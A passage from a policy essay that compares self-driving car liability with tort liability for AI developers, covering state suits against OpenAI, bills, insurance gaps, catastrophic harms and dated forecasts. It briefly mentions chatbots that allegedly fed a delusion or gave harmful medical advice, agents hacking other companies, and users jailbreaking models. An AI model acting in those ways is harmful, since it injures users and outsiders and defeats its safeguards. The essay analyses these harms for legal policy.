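A state suing to enforce its own consumer law can avoid many of the problems of tracing harm and getting into court, because it generally does not have to prove how the chatbot harmed each user and it never agreed to ChatGPT's terms of service. But a state's victory would be evidence that government enforcement can work, not that private tort suits can.

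Besides money, the states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict work on self-improving models unless developers can show that the models are aligned with human values, a condition that damages could not impose directly.

### Bills that would change the rules

Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability in California by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Another California law lets people sue the operators of companion chatbots over certain injuries. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, Rhode Island legislators have considered a bill that would go much further. Developers of some models would have to pay for injuries to non-users if a person who did what the model did would have been negligent or acted intentionally. The claimant would not have to show that the developer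 itself was careless.

Bills in Congress would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers in federal court under rules based on products liability, making it easier to prove a defect in states that do not treat software as a product. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some suits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make with AI, if the developers publish information about how their models work.

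The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would require developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce that duty. The act would also override some state laws, so whether it strengthened or weakened liability overall would depend on which state claims survived. Like the self-driving bills, all three bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them.

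## How much does the self-driving record tell us about AI?

The self-driving record is a useful guide to AI only where an AI harm resembles a car crash. Courts knew a great deal about cars before any car drove itself. In 1916, in *MacPherson v. Buick*, New York's highest court let a driver sue the manufacturer of a car whose wheel had collapsed, even though he had bought it from a dealer. Judges spent the next century refining the rules on crashes. They have had only a few years to consider harms such as a chatbot feeding a delusion, or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) breaking into another company's computers.

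| Feature | Cars | General AI systems | Prospects for tort law, compared with cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled law | A century of crash cases | A few early rulings | Worse |
| Insurance | Compulsory in almost every state | Optional, with more and more exclusions | Worse |
| Victim and place | A known person on a known road | Sometimes a known user, sometimes millions of people | Worse when the harm is spread out |
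| Last person to act | A driver with a duty to watch, or nobody | Often a user, who may be a child or a criminal | Worse |
| Size of the harm | Mostly thousands of dollars, sometimes millions | From a few cents to trillions of dollars | Worse at both ends |
| Benchmark | Human crashes per mile | None for most uses | Worse |
| Records | Sensor data, mostly held by the company | Conversation logs, which users often have too | Better for chatbots |
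| Defendants | Drivers, owners, carmakers, suppliers | A few large developers | Better, except for downloadable models |
| Number of users | A few thousand robotaxis | Hundreds of millions of people | Better, because courts see more cases |

### Where AI is harder

Because car insurance is compulsory, a crash victim can usually collect something. AI developers are not generally required to carry insurance, and insurers' exclusions for AI are still spreading. These exclusions now appear in professional as well as general liability policies, and most businesses have not checked their cover, according to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries mainly about the effect on companies that want to use AI. The exclusions also remove a source of pressure on developers,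 since an insurer that expects to pay for a company's mistakes has a reason to inspect its work.

Robotaxis can be compared with human drivers. A jury can ask what a careful driver would have done, and researchers can compare crashes per mile. If a chatbot talks to a million people in distress, nobody knows how many of them would have come to harm without it. Where AI does a professional's job, courts may borrow the standard for that profession. Law360 reported that the parents of the woman with epilepsy who died after reducing her medication allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence. A court could compare what ChatGPT told her with what a doctor would have advised.

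Negligence also depends on whether a company could have foreseen the harm. Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021), in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that sucked up the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a situation its designers may never have considered. They argue that developers cannot make such machines fully predictable, so courts should look for fault in how much developers test them and how clearly they explain the machines' limits. That works better for a vacuum cleaner, which has few uses, than for a model that people use for almost anything. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is the right framework at all if reasonable care cannot stop agents from harming outsiders. Under negligence, victims of such harm recover nothing.

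Many AI harms also involve a user's actions. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers a developer's argument that a user broke the chain of causation by jailbreaking the model, or tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. The article would allow that defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, because otherwise a developer could build weak safeguards and blame whoever got past them. Tesla made a similar argument about George McGee, the driver in the Key Largo crash, and the jury assigned him two-thirds of the blame. The record on driver assistance is therefore a better guide for chatbots than the record on robotaxis.

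An agent working alone looks more like a robotaxi, but Waymo built the software for its own fleet, while a business may use an agent that another company developed. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in October that it was unclear when an agent's actions would legally bind the organisation using it. The developer and the business could spend years arguing over who is responsible for what the agent did, a dispute that Waymo mostly avoids by running its own cars.

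Small harms can be hard to sue over. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points out that people often use an AI legal service because they cannot afford a lawyer, and they would need a lawyer to sue over its bad advice. For the most diffuse harms, there may be no one to sue. Weil imagines a developer whose release helps its rivals catch up, which leads another company to rush out a model that hurts someone. He thinks no court could plausibly hold the first developer liable.

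### Where AI is easier

Weil expects most AI harms to be easier to trace than climate damage, which nobody can link to one power station's emissions. Conversation logs help with tracing, and a user's family may already have them. By contrast, Oscar Nilsson, the motorcyclist who sued GM, would have needed the company's data to see what its car had detected.

The number of users may matter even more. Tesla launched Autopilot in October 2015 and first lost a jury trial over a fatal Autopilot crash almost ten years later. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and faced dozens of private suits within four years. Every ruling in those suits gives later claimants something to rely on, while robotaxi cases have given them very little.

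Chatbot developers may also have fewer defences than social media companies. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots. Chatbot companies are harder to describe as hosts for other people's words because they generate the text themselves.

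### Harms too large for any company to pay

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay all the damages it owes. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) uses two disasters to show how much harm AI could do. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a Katrina-sized disaster from two in 1,000 to one in 1,000. It prevents $125 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But a developer that could pay at most $20 billion would save only $20 million in expected liability. A developer would save money by taking the precaution only if it could pay more than $50 billion.

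A company that could pay at most $500 billion would lose the same amount whether a disaster cost $1 trillion or $16 trillion. Liability would give it a reason to make the disaster less likely, but not to make it smaller.

Self-driving cars offer almost no evidence on this problem. If one software error made all 4,000 Waymo cars crash on the same day, at a cost of $1 million each, Alphabet could pay the $4 billion bill.

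Insurance cannot cover a gap of this size. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimated that commercial insurers will cover at most about $20 billion for a single company, and that all American property and casualty insurers together had a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, roughly 7% of the pandemic's cost. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned in its share-sale filing that even the whole industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reported that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

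AI companies' inability to pay damages of around $20 billion is a smaller problem than it was. Trout concluded from mid-2025 figures that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much but that many start-ups could not. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $2 billion a year. According to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), it took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and at the end of June it had more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. But Anthropic has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power, so a large judgment could still ruin it if its sales stopped growing.

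Trout was surprised to conclude that the judgment-proof problem was not the AI industry's worst distortion. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for customers and the optimism of founders matter at least as much as the judgment-proof problem. This is a hunch, and Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks. If he is right, though, developers may underreact to liability even for harms they could afford to pay for.

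Friedman would make other AI companies pay whatever the responsible company could not, as insurers in many states do when one of them fails. That would provide more money and give developers a reason to watch one another. The plan would still depend on a court finding the responsible company liable, and even the whole industry might not be able to pay for a pandemic.

### Are cars the wrong comparison?

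AI is also often compared to medicines. A patient who has a heart attack while taking a painkiller usually cannot prove that the pill caused it, but a trial can show that people taking the drug have more heart attacks than people who don't. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after such a trial, and in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims. Lawsuits over medicines depend heavily on tests that regulators require or expect, so the comparison supports combining liability with compulsory testing and is poor evidence that liability works alone.

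Software is a less hopeful precedent. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. Delta Air Lines estimated its loss at about $500 million, but CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited the company's liability to less than $10 million, under 2% of Delta's estimate. AI developers use similar limits, though Franzen reports that Anthropic is unsure whether they will hold up for agents. These contracts bind only customers, so a developer could be well protected against claims from businesses that buy its model but still exposed to claims from people those businesses hurt.

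Nuclear power is the usual comparison for AI catastrophes. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommended copying the main features of nuclear liability law. The developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault and up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. Weil objects that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He also argues that a limit on liability makes sense only if the purpose is to compensate victims, because it leaves the public with the largest risks. His objection is strong as far as incentives go. American reactors have operated under strict federal licensing, so it is hard to know how much liability and insurance contributed to their safety.

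Stan compares the AI suits to those against tobacco companies, which suggest that plaintiffs could win a lot of money but may wait a long time for it. Smokers began suing in the 1950s and collected almost nothing for four decades. Then the states sued, and in 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 of them more than $200 billion over 25 years. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October used the same lawyers and many identical passages, and suggests that Meta's settlement in August may have encouraged them.

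### How confident can a five-step argument be?

To conclude that tort law will make AI developers careful enough, an optimist needs claimants to trace the harm, win and collect. She also needs awards to match the harm and developers to act in advance. Suppose she thinks each of these five premises is 80% likely and that they are independent:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Someone who is 80% sure of each of an argument's five independent premises should be only about 33% sure that all five are true. To be 80% sure of the conclusion, she would need to be about 96% sure of each premise. Marchant and Lindor's argument that liability may block self-driving cars also had five uncertain steps, which could support about as much confidence as their "may" expressed.

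The premises are probably not independent. For example, a law requiring developers to keep and disclose records would help claimants both trace harm and prove fault. Suppose courts and legislatures have an even chance of being helpful, and each premise is 95% likely if they are and 65% likely if they aren't. Each premise is still 80% likely on average, but the chance that all five hold rises to 44%. If the premises were always either all true or all false, it would be 80%.

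One premise can also make another less likely. The closer an award comes to the full damage from a catastrophe, the less likely the company is to be able to pay it. If no two premises ever failed together, the five 20% chances of failure would add up to 100%, and the argument would never hold. A forecaster can avoid much of this difficulty by estimating how likely each premise is if the earlier ones are true. If all five estimates are 80%, the chance that every premise holds is 33%, however the premises are correlated.

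Tort law can still be valuable if some of the premises fail. Suppose each failed premise halves a developer's incentive to be careful instead of eliminating it. If the premises are independent, the average incentive is 59% of the ideal, although the full incentive exists only 33% of the time. "Tort law will make developers more careful" is therefore a much safer forecast than "tort law will make developers careful enough", and people who disagree about AI liability may be defending different forecasts.

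Developers could be careful because of regulators, customers or their own fears even if most of the premises about tort law were false, so the 33% is also not the chance that they will be careful.

### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

The errors in the car forecasts suggest some working rules. The first is to give a date. Nobody can score the prediction that self-driving cars would be "common" without knowing when, and Dean Ball's view that the common law is well suited to the "near to medium term" has the same weakness.

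A forecast should also state its conditions. Many lawyers who wrote about self-driving cars assumed, without saying so, that households would own them. For AI, the important conditions include whether people run models on a developer's servers or on their own computers, and whether Congress overrides state law.

Forecasters need to predict separately who will pay for harm and whether liability will change anyone's behavior. Robotaxi companies pay for their crashes, as expected, but most of Tesla's corrections to Autopilot came after regulators acted. Someone who predicted only that "liability will work" could call that forecast right or wrong based on the same record.

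Legal forecasts should also allow for years of delay. If AI cases take as long to reach a verdict as the Key Largo suit did, a jury will decide in 2032 whether a model released in 2026 was defective, after its developer has replaced it several times.

The following five forecasts, all about the United States, apply these rules. They count only events after December 5, 2026.

| Forecast | Deadline | Rough chance |
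|---|---|---|
| A judge refuses to dismiss a negligence claim against a chatbot developer by someone whom a user hurt, or by that person's family | December 31, 2027 | 60–80% |
| A jury finds a chatbot developer liable for a death or physical injury | December 31, 2028 | 50–70% |
| An appeals court upholds such a verdict | December 31, 2029 | 10–30% |
| Congress enacts a national rule on when injured people can sue AI developers, whether it helps or blocks them | January 3, 2029 | 5–20% |
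| A court record or company document shows that a developer delayed or restricted a model, before it had hurt anyone, partly for fear of lawsuits | December 31, 2029 | 20–40% |

The ranges are rough judgements, and a scorer could use their midpoints. The first range is fairly high because a judge only needs to find that a claim could succeed if the allegations are true. The second is lower because developers can settle, as Character.AI did and Tesla did in most of its cases.

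If there is a 60% chance of the verdict and then a 30% chance that an appeals court upholds it in time, the chance of both is 18%. The Key Largo verdict was still under appeal after sixteen months, which suggests that 30% is not too low.

The fourth range is low mainly because Congress has failed to pass a self-driving law since 2017. But in autumn 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

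Only the last forecast is about conduct, and it is the hardest to settle. Companies rarely publish their lawyers' advice, and Audi's reasons for abandoning its level 3 system became known only because people told a reporter. If no document appears by 2030, that could mean either that developers ignored the threat of lawsuits or that they took it seriously in private.
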